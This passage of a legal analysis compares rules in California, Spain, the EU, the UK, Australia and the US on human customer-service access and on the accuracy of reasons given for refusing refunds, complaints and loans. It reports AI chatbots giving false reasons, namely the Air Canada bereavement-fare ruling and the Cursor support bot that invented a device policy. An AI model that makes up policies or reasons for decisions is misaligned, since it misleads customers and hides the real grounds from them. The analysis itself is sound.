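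A business can sometimes miss these deadlines without breaking the law. It meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed to achieve compliance, so a shop with sensible staffing doesn't break the law if one customer waits 40 minutes. Outages, emergencies and unforeseen events beyond the business's control also excuse it.

Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, so customers cannot sue under it. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law exempts hospitals, lines used only by staff or for dealings between businesses, and telephone and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's rules. It also exempts credit bureaus, so an applicant who lost a loan because of an error in her credit report can't use it to reach the bureau. The law does not affect duties under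 other laws.

This access may not lead to a review, because a "customer service agent" is anyone who provides direct customer service or support for the business. The definition does not require training, access to the decision record or authority over refunds, so a contractor who can see only the customer's messages qualifies. The law also does not require the agent to reconsider a decision or check its reasons, whereas Colorado's rules on automated decisions define what meaningful human review involves.

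The bill's author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, said customers deserve "a real human who can understand their situation and help solve the problem", but the definition never included that ability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included his statement in its analysis of the bill.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed the June version of the bill in a letter, *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026). They asked whether any live representative would satisfy the deadline, or only one able to resolve the issue, such as a fraud, technical support or language specialist. The final text still requires only a customer service agent, so under its ordinary meaning any agent will do.

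Suppose the headphones shop were large enough for AB 1609 to apply and its customer lived in California. Her emails would not start the 15-minute period, because the law excludes email, web forms and voicemail, so she would have to use the shop's chat or telephone line. If she typed "agent" into the chat, an employee might join within 15 minutes, read the refusal letter and repeat that the headphones show signs of use. Or the employee might open the order, see that the system counted the 30 days from the wrong date and pay the refund. The shop would have complied in both cases. The outcome depends on the permissions and instructions the shop gives its staff, which AB 1609 does not regulate.

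AB 1609 also bans companies from presenting a chatbot as human, and requires a clear disclosure if a reasonable person would probably mistake it for a person. This helps the customer tell whether she has reached a person. But the rule covers systems that respond to what a user types or says, so it probably doesn't cover a refusal letter that a model wrote and an employee sent.

### Spain regulates the reply as well as the conversation

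Spain's law covers many more companies. *Ley 10/2025*, published in the country's official gazette (BOE, 2025), applies to water, gas and electricity suppliers, passenger transport, postal services, telecommunications and finance, regardless of company size. Other companies that sell mainly to consumers in Spain must comply if, in the previous year, they had at least 250 workers, turnover above 50 million euros or a balance sheet above 43 million euros. Companies in the same group count together toward these thresholds. Sector-specific rules take priority for finance and telecommunications.

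The law's operative provision gives companies twelve months to adapt, although the preamble mentions six. Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, a certification company's summary, puts the deadline at 28 December 2026.

Spanish law allows companies to use AI in customer service, but an automated system can't be the only option. A customer dealing with a chatbot must be able to ask for a person at any point. That person must answer in real time and identify themselves. The law requires companies to handle 95% of such requests in under three minutes on average.

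Under the Spanish law, a customer who is dissatisfied with the answer can ask for a supervisor or a specialised quality department. The company must transfer her during the same conversation or, if it can't do so within three minutes, contact her later that working day. AB 1609 has no equivalent. A supervisor is more likely than a first-line agent to have authority over refunds, but the Spanish law doesn't require supervisors to have it. Staff must have suitable training for their sector, and the company must equip the service to do its job. Telecommunications customers have a weaker right, because the amended sector law guarantees them access to a person but expressly excludes access to a supervisor.

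The rules on written replies matter more for the reasons. A company must resolve a query, complaint or other request within 15 working days, or five days for disputes over bills and wrongful charges. Its reply must address every point the customer raised. If the company refuses the request, it must give precise and complete reasons and may not give a generic answer. The reply must also direct the customer to bodies that settle disputes out of court.

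A company does not avoid these duties by calling a complaint something else internally. The law defines a complaint by what the customer communicates, and also covers any dealings about the performance of a contract, such as cancellations. The request to return the headphones is probably covered, so a large enough shop would owe the customer a reasoned reply.

The headphones letter appears to meet the standard because it answers the customer's question and gives a reason specific to her order. But its reasons can hardly be complete, since it cites signs of use when the system refused the refund because of the date. The law doesn't mention this kind of error, so a regulator or court would have to decide. Companies must prove that they complied, so if a consumer authority questioned the letter, the shop would have to defend it even though its own record gives the reason as "return period expired".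 However, the authority would first need a reason to ask, and the customer can't easily provide one because she has seen only the letter.

The ban on generic answers could also encourage companies to use language models. A template such as "your request does not meet our conditions" is generic, and someone would have to write dozens of more specific templates to replace it. A model can write a specific paragraph for every customer at almost no cost. But if the model has no access to the decision record, the rule could lead companies to replace vague letters with detailed but false ones.

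Companies must evaluate their service every year against the law's quality standards, including those for reasoned replies. An accredited auditor then checks the measurements, with an allowed error of 5% for each standard. This works well for waiting times, because a telephone system records them automatically. But the law doesn't define how to measure whether reasons are precise and complete. A shop might count the refusal letters that contain a specific reason, and the headphones letter would count as a success. A better audit would compare a sample of letters with the decision records.

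The audit rules don't apply to banks and other financial firms, which have their own supervisors. But the same law also rewrote these firms' complaint procedure, and the new procedure is closer to a real review. A financial firm must separate its complaints department from its commercial and operational departments so that the complaints department can decide independently. The department can request information and evidence from the rest of the firm. It normally has one month to issue a decision that answers every point and is based on the contract, the applicable rules and good financial practice. If it departs from its approach in earlier, similar cases, it must explain why.

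A department that requested the scorecard record of a refused loan could discover that the refusal letter gave the wrong reason. However, the department acts only after a complaint, and these rules govern its reply to that complaint, not the refusal letter. The complaint must also concern poor service or a broken offer. An applicant who merely disagrees with a refusal may struggle to meet that definition, although she would have a better argument if the stated reason were false.

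### Food deliveries and online finance

California's food-delivery law, AB 578, is more specific about what the customer should get. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Food delivery platforms* (2025) gives DoorDash, Uber Eats and Grubhub as examples of the businesses it covers. According to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), a platform must refund the full price if it fails to deliver an order or delivers the wrong one, and part of the price if items are missing. Tasting Table's *California Cracks Down On Food Delivery Apps In 2026* (2026) reports that platforms must return the money directly, not as app credit.

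Platforms must provide a clear way to contact a person, but they can use an automated system first. If that system can't address the customer's concern, she must be able to connect promptly with a person who can take it up. The law sets no specific time limit, and it is unclear about when automation has failed. A platform could claim that a chatbot addressed the concern by refusing a refund and giving a reason.

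California Legislative Information's *AB 578* exempts a platform from paying a full refund if it "determines that the customer was responsible for the nondelivery". For example, a courier might leave a meal at number 12 instead of number 21, and the app might tell the customer that she entered the wrong address. The person she reaches could compare the address on the order with the courier's delivery photo. The duty to address her concern suggests that someone should make that comparison, but it doesn't clearly require that person to reopen the platform's finding.

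AB 578 wouldn't apply to the headphones, because an electronics shop is not a food platform. A comparable rule for returns would at least give the employee something definite to check, such as whether the customer wrote within 30 days of delivery. He could then reach the right outcome even if the letter gave a false reason. Without one, he can apply only the shop's own terms.

EU Directive 2023/2673 protects consumers at an earlier stage, when they arrange financial services such as savings accounts or insurance online or by telephone. Before a consumer signs, the firm must explain the contract's main features and its possible effects on her, including the consequences of missed payments. If the firm uses online tools, such as a chatbot or an automated adviser, she has a right to human intervention on request. After signing, she keeps this right only "in justified cases". The directive sets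 no response time.

The right to reach a person is in the directive's article on explaining a proposed contract, so it is best read as a right to have someone explain the product, for example what an insurance policy excludes. A refused applicant has no offer left to explain. The directive doesn't specify whether she can still ask for human intervention at that point, and it doesn't require anyone to check the reasons for refusing her. Where EU legislation on a specific financial product has its own rules on explanations, as it does for consumer credit, those rules apply instead.

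The directive does not apply to the headphones refund, because selling headphones is not a financial service. If the customer had bought separate insurance for them online, she could have asked a person at the insurer to explain the policy. That person would have had no part in the shop's decision on the return.

### Proposals in New York City and Congress

New York City has also proposed customer-service rules. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists the city's consumer protection chapter among those the department plans to amend between July 2026 and June 2027. The agenda creates no rights, so the headphones customer could rely on new rules only after the city adopts them. Even then, they would help her only if the person who answers has to consider her dispute of the refusal.

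U.S. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in 2025. According to a trade-press description included in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the bill would require call-centre agents to disclose where they are and whether they are AI, and to transfer customers to a centre in the United States on request. The committee described federal efforts as unsuccessful up to June 2026. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

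The federal bill is mainly about where customer-service work takes place. It would let the headphones customer insist on speaking to someone in the United States, but that person might see the same letter on the screen and have no more power to change the decision than a colleague abroad.

### The argument over cost and deadlines

Labour unions were the main backers of AB 1609. The Communications Workers of America's District 9 sponsored it, and TechEquity, a consumer and worker advocacy group, supported it. The union argued that chatbots trap people in repetitive loops and scripted answers, which can have serious consequences when someone needs medicine or other essential services. It also wanted to protect jobs. In the Senate committee's analysis, a coalition of unions accused companies of using chatbots to replace qualified employees who can handle new and complex problems.

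These arguments support each other to some extent. A company can't connect customers to a person within 15 minutes if it has dismissed nearly everyone who could answer. But the law sets no minimum number of employees and allows contractors, so its effect on jobs is uncertain. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations could not verify how many Californians hold the kind of job at risk (*AB 1609 (Zbur)*, 2026).

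The evidence that consumers want access to people is stronger. The Assembly privacy committee cites an Ipsos survey in which 88% of respondents preferred to deal with a human and 85% said they usually needed one to solve their problem. Only 35% thought chatbots solved problems effectively. The Senate committee cites another survey, which a company executive reported in *Forbes*, in which 81% of 594 consumers would rather wait at least a minute for a person than get an AI assistant immediately. Both surveys date from 2024 or earlier, before the newest customer-service models. Neither measures how often an employee finds a false reason that a chatbot or letter has given.

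Business groups objected to the cost, especially when demand changes quickly. If 60 customers an hour ask for a person and each conversation takes ten minutes, the company needs at least ten employees on duty. If a storm delays thousands of parcels and requests rise to 240 an hour, it needs at least 40. A company required to answer everyone within minutes would have to keep many employees idle on normal days or miss the deadline during surges. CalChamber warned that businesses might have to staff for peak demand all the time and that consumers would share the cost.

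The groups also opposed a single deadline for very different industries. An electricity company may need to put a fallen power line ahead of a billing question, and a bank may need time to verify who is calling. Internet Works, an association of online companies, argued that the bill treated apps, subscriptions and marketplaces alike. It said many customers already get faster and better support from AI, and it feared that some companies would replace useful AI tools with static help pages.

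These objections had more force against earlier versions of AB 1609. *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), a March submission from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, criticised a five-minute deadline and a ten-minute limit on total hold time. Lawmakers later extended these limits to 15 minutes and an hour, and added the good-faith standard and the option of an appointment. That option answers much of the staffing objection, because a company can move conversations from a busy afternoon to the next morning. The final text also excuses power and telecommunications outages and determines residence by account address, as CalChamber had requested.

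CalChamber did not get everything it wanted. It proposed penalties of $2,500 and $5,000, half the final amounts, and 48 hours for a callback. It also wanted customers to have the right to a person only if the chatbot couldn't address their concern, as in the food-delivery law. That condition would have been a serious problem for a customer refused for a false but convincing reason, since the company could argue that the chatbot had addressed her concern. Under the final text, she can ask for a person without first showing that the chatbot failed.

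Spain's three-minute standard is harder to meet than California's, and companies there can't offer an appointment in place of the first conversation. They have some flexibility because the standard is an average for 95% of requests and the law lets them vary staff and technology with seasonal demand.

The business groups also warned that strict deadlines push employees to value speed over accuracy, an argument that deserves more attention from supporters of human review. An employee with a long queue can repeat the letter in a minute, but checking it against the decision record takes longer. AB 1609 limits waiting time rather than the length of a conversation, but time on hold while the agent investigates counts towards its limits.

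CalChamber therefore asked whether an agent could arrange a callback when a case needed more time. The final text allows an appointment instead of the first connection, but doesn't mention one for later waits. A court would probably accept a next-day callback under the good-faith standard if the agent needed the time to find the real reason for a refusal. But a company that wanted to be safe could have its agents repeat the letter and end the call.

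## Which rules govern the reasons for refusing a refund or rejecting a complaint?

Businesses in the United States, the EU and the UK may not mislead consumers, and financial firms must also investigate complaints and explain why they reject them. These duties apply whether a person or a language model wrote the text. A company that sends a false letter may still break the law even if having an employee repeat the letter over the phone satisfies a law on human access. Companies are responsible for the false reasons they give, but they can generally choose how to avoid giving them.

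### A bereavement fare at Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. According to the tribunal, Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could still apply for the reduction "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that nobody could claim after travelling.

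Moffatt also phoned the airline. An employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all amounts are in Canadian dollars), but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule on late claims. Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and $845.38 for the flight back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, and an employee admitted that it contained "misleading words". The airline offered a $200 coupon but no refund.

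Air Canada told the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should trust one part of a website more than another, or have to check one against the other. Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms also failed, because the airline never produced them.

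Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation and found all five elements: Air Canada owed Moffatt, as a customer, reasonable care in what it told them; its statement was wrong; it made the statement carelessly; Moffatt reasonably relied on it; and Moffatt lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded $812.02, made up of $650.88 for the difference in fares, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

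Moffatt should have received $20 more. The decision puts the cost of the two tickets at $1,630.36 and the reduced fares with taxes at $979.48, but the correct totals are $1,640.36 and $969.48. Readers can find these errors because Rivers listed every fare and tax. They couldn't check the arithmetic behind a refusal letter that gave only a conclusion.

The ruling carries limited authority. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to the law firm Lerners, and Business Law Today points out that it is not a court. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. That uncertainty hardly affects the reasoning, since Rivers would have held the airline responsible for a fixed web page too.

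For refusal letters, the timing matters more. Moffatt read the false statement before buying the tickets and could show what relying on it had cost. The customer with the headphones had already paid when the shop told her that they showed signs of use. If the shop was right to refuse because of the date, the false reason only led her to spend an afternoon and take some photographs. If it was wrong to refuse, it owes her the refund under its own terms, whatever reason the letter gave. The false reason costs her the 180 euros only if it persuades her to give up.

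### An invented policy at Cursor

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a program that helps people write code, found that switching between devices logged them out. One asked customer support why and received an email signed "Sam", which explained that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", as quoted by eWeek. The company had no such policy, and Sam was a bot, as Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue*. The news spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised for the incorrect response and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

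This incident is closer to the headphones letter than the Air Canada case is. A customer had a problem, asked for the reason and got a plausible one that had nothing to do with the cause. But it came to light unusually easily, because many technically skilled people had the same problem at the same time and discussed it publicly. A customer who is refused a refund seldom knows anyone else who received a similar letter.

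### When is a false reason unlawful?

General consumer law applies even if the customer, unlike Moffatt, did not buy something because of the false statement. The main tests are similar in the three jurisdictions.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 |
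| When a statement breaks the law | It is likely to mislead consumers on a point that matters to their decisions | It is false or likely to deceive, and likely to change a consumer's decision | It is false or misleading, and likely to change a consumer's decision |
| Whose understanding counts | A consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances | The average consumer | The average consumer |
| Whether the company must intend to mislead | No | No | No |

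The EU and UK tests expressly cover decisions after a purchase, including whether to use a contractual right, so a false reason that leads a customer to drop her refund request can break the law. In the United States, her choice to stop disputing a refusal would probably also count as a decision affected by the false reason. She cannot sue under the federal act, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, but state consumer laws often let individuals bring claims.

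Under EU law, a single letter to one customer can be a misleading practice. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled on a Hungarian cable company, UPC, that had given a customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for. He therefore cancelled too late, and the company billed him for the extra time. The court held that this was a misleading practice even though it affected only one person, the company had made an honest mistake, and the customer could have found the right date himself. EU law also lets courts and authorities demand evidence for a trader's factual claims and treat the claims as inaccurate if the trader has none. The headphones shop would have trouble providing such evidence, because nobody inspected the headphones.

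A stated reason can be true and still be unfaithful if it isn't what decided the case. Suppose the headphones really were scratched, but the shop refused the refund because of the date and its letter mentioned only the scratches, leaving the customer with the wrong idea of why she was refused. EU law can cover accurate information that deceives, but an authority would have to show that knowing the real reason would probably have changed what she did. That is easy if the parcel arrived late, since she would have disputed the date, but difficult if the shop could properly have refused on both grounds. In that case, consumer law may not cover the false explanation at all.

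*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in March 2026, says a company is as responsible under consumer law for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another firm supplied the agent. In the CMA's refund example, someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers and check that its decisions reflect each request and any differences in time limits. If the agent keeps overlooking an extended returns policy, the company should quickly correct the agent's prompts or workflow.

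The CMA also wants "a human in the loop" who actively checks that the agent decides correctly. This comes close to requiring human review, but it is guidance on how to comply with the law. A regular review of exchanges will also usually take place after customers have received their answers. The CMA does not mention comparing the stated reason with the recorded one, which would reveal the mismatch in the headphones letter.

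Companies have reason to take the guidance seriously. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to order redress and fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### What financial firms must explain when they reject a complaint

Financial firms have stricter duties once a customer complains. *DISP 1.4 Complaints resolution rules*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires a firm to investigate "competently, diligently and impartially" and obtain more information where necessary. The firm must assess whether to uphold the complaint and what redress to offer, then explain its assessment and decision in a way that is "fair, clear and not misleading".

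A customer who relies on this rule does not have to show that a false reason changed what she did, because the firm owes her an explanation that is not misleading either way. The rule would therefore apply if a bank or insurer answered a complaint with a letter citing real scratches that played no part in its decision. The duty to investigate also limits how firms can use language models. A bank that only gave a model the complaint and the original refusal and asked it to defend the decision would not have investigated the complaint, even if the reply reached the right result.

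The FCA places these duties on the firm and does not specify that a person must investigate, write the reply or check it. The FCA's *DISP 1.3 Complaints handling rules* requires each firm to appoint an individual, normally a senior one, to oversee its compliance, but that person does not have to read the replies. These two sets of rules do not appear to stop a firm from leaving the whole job to a model, provided that the investigation and explanation are good enough.

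Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), is more precise about what a reply must contain. ASIC's *Regulatory Guide 271* (2020) gives firms 30 days to answer most complaints in writing. A firm that rejects a complaint must address the issues the customer raised, state its findings on the important facts and cite the information that supports them. It must also give enough detail for the customer to understand the basis of the decision and judge whether to take the matter further. These requirements are binding because a legal instrument incorporates them (ASIC, 2021).

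Suppose the customer has insured her headphones with an Australian company. They break, and the insurer declines her claim because she reported the damage too late, but the letter, written by a language model, gives wear and tear as the reason. If she complains and the insurer repeats the claim about wear in its reply, it must refer to evidence, such as a technician's report, and it has none. A model could invent a report as easily as it invented the reason, but an invented report is easier to expose because the customer can ask for a copy.

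Loan applicants may not get a written reply to a complaint. A firm does not have to send one if it closes the complaint within five business days, either because the customer is satisfied or because it has given an explanation or apology and can reasonably do nothing more. One of ASIC's examples of the second case is a complaint that only concerns a refusal of credit. A lender could therefore phone the applicant who scored 620 points, repeat that her income was too low and close the complaint. She is entitled to a written reply if she asks for one, but she has to know to ask. Firms must always reply in writing to complaints about declined insurance claims.

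ASIC does not require a human to write or review the reasons, although it assumes throughout its guide that people handle complaints. Firms must have enough staff and give the relevant employees authority to resolve complaints. ASIC also advises that, where possible, staff who were not involved in the matter should consider the complaint. This advice is not binding, and it leaves open whether a model may review a refusal it wrote.

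The Federal Court of Australia considered uninformative reasons in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Telstra Super Pty Ltd* (2026), a case about how the trustee of a pension fund had handled complaints. A firm that cannot answer a complaint in time must normally tell the customer why, and the court found that Telstra Super had failed to do so in 83 cases. It had sent members standard notices stating that the investigation was continuing. Justice Neskovcin held that this was "not a 'reason'" for the delay (quoted in GRC Report's *Federal Court Ruling Against Telstra Super Puts Complaint Handling Standards in Spotlight*).

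Ashurst's *Cause for Complaint?*, a law firm's summary, explains that Telstra Super should have considered, for each complaint, why it could not answer in time. Instead it sent the same wording whenever it missed the deadline. The judge also rejected its argument that it had in effect resolved 18 complaints within five business days, because Telstra Super had not treated them as closed at the time.

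The case concerned delays, but the reasoning could cause problems for firms whose models write reasons without access to the decision record. Their letters would be more specific than Telstra Super's notices, but would give reasons the firm had not considered when it decided. Customers get less help from the court's finding that the notices, though uninformative, were not misleading, and from its rejection of ASIC's wider claim that the trustee had failed to provide its services efficiently, honestly and fairly.

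### EU platforms must involve staff, but not in refund disputes

EU law requires people to take part in some complaint decisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a user's post must send that user a clear and specific statement of reasons. In it, the platform must give the facts behind the decision and disclose whether it used automated means to reach it.

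The user can then complain to the platform under Article 20. If her complaint shows that the post broke neither the law nor the platform's terms, the platform must restore it. The platform must also give her a reasoned decision. Article 20(6), which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, requires suitably qualified employees to supervise these decisions and bars platforms from taking them "solely on the basis of automated means".

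A platform therefore cannot leave complaints entirely to a model. But supervision does not necessarily require an employee to read every reply, and Article 20(6) does not require anyone to compare the stated reason with the system's record. It also applies only to the complaint, so software can still remove the post on its own. The smallest companies are exempt.

Most disputes over money fall outside Article 20, which covers restrictions that platforms impose because of what users post. It does not cover a shop's refusal to refund its own goods, or disputes over late deliveries, telephone bills, insurance claims and loans. The same is true when a customer buys through a marketplace, because she is still disputing a purchase. If a marketplace closes a customer's account because she returned too many items, she probably has no claim under Article 20 either, unless something she posted led to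 the closure.

This can produce odd results. Suppose the customer bought her headphones from a marketplace that also hosts reviews. If it deletes her angry review as fake and she complains, qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint. The Digital Services Act gives her no such right when the marketplace refuses to refund her 180 euros, so she must look to other law, such as Spain's duty to give complete reasons or data-protection rights over automated decisions. Article 12 of the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, bars online intermediaries from offering only automated means of contact, so she can at least reach a person, but it doesn't entitle her to have that person review the refusal.

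The difference reflects the act's purpose. Platforms automatically remove enormous numbers of posts, and human rights bodies had called for human review because wrongful removals restrict free expression. Refusing a refund does not raise that concern, although the customer may care more about the money than the review.

### What an ombudsman can do with a false reason

A customer whose bank or insurer rejects her complaint can often take it to an ombudsman, an independent body that settles disputes without charging consumers. The UK has the Financial Ombudsman Service, and Australia has the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA). Unlike the customer, an ombudsman can obtain the firm's internal records. In March 2026, the FCA added guidance to its rules clarifying that firms should comply with the UK ombudsman's directions on evidence and its requests for information.

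In the insurance example, the ombudsman might find the entry "reported late" in the claim record, although the insurer's letter gave wear and tear as the reason for refusal. The insurer will probably argue that the late report justified its refusal anyway. But the customer can now answer the real reason, perhaps by showing that the delay did not affect the insurer's ability to assess the damage. The ombudsman can consider all the evidence, not just the reason in the letter, when deciding whether the refusal was fair, and can order the insurer to pay. Even if the refusal was fair, the ombudsman may award the customer compensation for the trouble that the false explanation caused.

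Ombudsmen usually leave lending decisions to the lender's commercial judgement. If a lender refused a loan because of "insufficient income" and that reason turned out to be false, the applicant would therefore be more likely to receive a correct explanation, and perhaps some compensation, than the loan.

If the letter was false because the model never received the reason code, many other letters probably were too, so the discovery may also help other customers. AFCA must report a systemic issue to a regulator within 15 days of concluding that there is one. In the UK, the FCA requires firms to look for problems that recur across complaints and fix them where reasonable. It also advises firms to consider whether customers who never complained should receive redress.

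All this depends on the ombudsman asking for what the system recorded when it made the decision. If a case worker requests only the correspondence, the letters will agree with one another, because a model that wrote the complaint reply from the refusal letter would have repeated the reason given there.

In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service argues that consumers must be able to understand how firms reached outcomes that AI helped to shape. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the ombudsman would also like the FCA to set clear expectations for firms to give both consumers and itself a clear rationale. The blog also reports that the ombudsman currently receives very few complaints about firms' use of AI. The low number is weak evidence that the explanations are accurate, because customers complain about the refusal,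 and most have no way of knowing that a model wrote the reason.

The Financial Ombudsman Service also receives AI-assisted submissions from the complainants' side. It has described some from professional representatives that ran to about 200 pages and contained multiple inaccuracies, in reply to provisional decisions of six to eight pages. Handling these submissions leaves case workers less time to compare letters with decision records.

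Shops are often outside any such scheme. The headphones customer may be able to go to a small-claims court or a voluntary dispute service, but she would probably have to ask for the decision record herself.

### Would liability make human review unnecessary?

If companies already have to pay for false reasons, a separate duty to have people review them may seem redundant. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, wrote after the Cursor incident that AI cannot take responsibility for its mistakes, so the company's leaders must. On this view, the law should hold companies liable for false reasons and let them choose how to prevent them. A shop could link its letters to the reason codes or go back to fixed templates, and either might prevent more errors than an employee who skims hundreds of letters a day. Liability also covers small shops, which laws on human access often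 exempt.

This argument depends on someone discovering that the reason is false. Moffatt had a screenshot he could compare with the airline's website, and an employee admitted the mistake in writing. It still took him 15 months from the purchase to get $812.02. Cursor's users could compare their experiences with each other. A customer who receives a plausible refusal letter usually has nothing to compare it with.

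An example with invented figures shows how this affects a company's incentives. Suppose a British shop sends 100,000 refusal letters a year and 3,000 of them (3%) give a false reason. If one in 50 of the customers who receive these finds out, and one in ten of those makes a successful claim, the shop pays six claims a year. At £150 each, they cost £900. Having an employee spend two minutes checking every letter, at £24 an hour, would cost £80,000, so customers' claims alone give the shop no financial reason to check.

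The risk of a fine could make it worthwhile to check every letter. If the shop has a turnover of £60 million, the CMA could fine it up to £6 million, and a 1.4% yearly chance of the maximum fine would outweigh the cost of checking. But the maximum is unlikely for this kind of error. With a fine of £600,000, the yearly chance would have to be about 13% to justify the checks, which is high for a practice that produces few complaints.

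The figures also weaken the case for a duty to check every letter. An employee could compare 1,000 randomly chosen letters with the decision records for £800 and would expect to find about 30 false reasons, enough to show that something was wrong with the system. A credible threat of fines might well persuade the shop to do this. It could then repair the system for future customers, but about 2,970 people would already have received false reasons in letters that nobody had checked. They would learn the real reasons only if the shop chose to trace them or a regulator made it do so.

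## What reasons must a US lender give, and must a person check them?

A US lender that refuses a loan must give accurate reasons, even if a false one would not have changed what the applicant did. Federal law regulates these reasons far more closely than general consumer law regulates a shop's refusal letter. But no person has to check the reasons before they are sent, and applicants have no general right to have a person reconsider a refusal.

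### The adverse action notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements the act through Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* contains the rules on notices, which protect people and businesses that apply for credit, and existing customers when a lender closes their account or worsens its terms.

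A lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal notice must normally be in writing, and must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. She has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer, so she might not learn the reasons until four months after applying. The lender may give them by phone, but must confirm them in writing if she asks in writing.

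The rules are less strict for small lenders and for applications from larger businesses. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can do all of this orally. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

A lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or reach the required score. The lender in the earlier example therefore can't just tell its applicant that she scored 620 points and needed 640. Under the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". This is close to a legal duty of faithfulness, because a lender breaks the rule if it gives a plausible reason that played no part in the refusal.

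When a lender combines a score with a person's judgement, the commentary requires the reasons to come from the stage the applicant failed, whether that was the score or the underwriter's assessment. Some lenders send applicants in a grey band between approval and refusal to an underwriter. If the underwriter refuses them, the letter must give reasons from both stages. For example, if this lender sends everyone with 610 to 639 points to an underwriter, who turns an applicant down because her job is temporary, a language model connected only to the scorecard would leave out the job.

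### Choosing the reasons from a score

Regulation B does not set the number of reasons a lender must give. According to its commentary, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, so four is the usual maximum. But a lender may not drop a principal reason to keep the list short.

The commentary describes two ways to find the reasons behind a score. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the passing mark. The lender then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

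Suppose the 680-point reference applicant from the earlier example matches the average of all applicants on every factor, and the 645-point one matches the average of those who narrowly passed. A lender may lawfully use either comparison, although high utilisation ranks first among the reasons in one and third in the other. The choice hardly matters in this example, because the lender can list utilisation, the missed payment and the short history either way, and Regulation B doesn't prescribe an order. With a scorecard of 30 factors, the choice could determine which four the lender gives the applicant as reasons. Still, both comparisons use the average of a whole group, which makes it harder for a lender to pick a convenient reference applicant afterwards.

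A lender can use another method if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison. The commentary doesn't mention SHAP or define how similar the results must be. It also assumes that each factor has its own points, which is true of a scorecard but not of many modern models. A lender that relies on SHAP values therefore has to make its own case that they qualify.

Whatever the method, the lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must also disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The rules are probably written this way because scoring systems are based on statistical patterns in past repayments, and a lender may know that a factor predicts default without knowing why. But an applicant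 who reads "age of automobile" can't tell whether her car is too old or too new.

### The credit report brings a second list

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a decision relies at least partly on a consumer report, the file that a credit bureau keeps on a person. It covers insurers and landlords as well as lenders. Under section 1681m of title 15 of the U.S. Code, the lender must name the bureau and explain that the bureau did not make the decision. It must also tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request a free copy of the report and that she can dispute any errors in it.

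If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. There are normally up to four factors, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them, and the act requires the lender to list them in order of importance.

These key factors explain the credit score, which may not be what decided the application. Suppose the 620-point applicant's bureau score was lower mainly because she had recently opened several accounts, a factor the lender's own scorecard ignores. The letter would have to list recent accounts as a key factor but not as one of the lender's reasons. Giving only the bureau's list would not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

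Some of Regulation B's model notices contain the text that both acts require, so a lender can send one letter (Federal Register, 2011). The form lists the lender's reasons and the bureau's factors under separate headings. A language model that combines them in one friendly paragraph could easily present the bureau's factors as the lender's reasons.

### What the sample forms can and can't do

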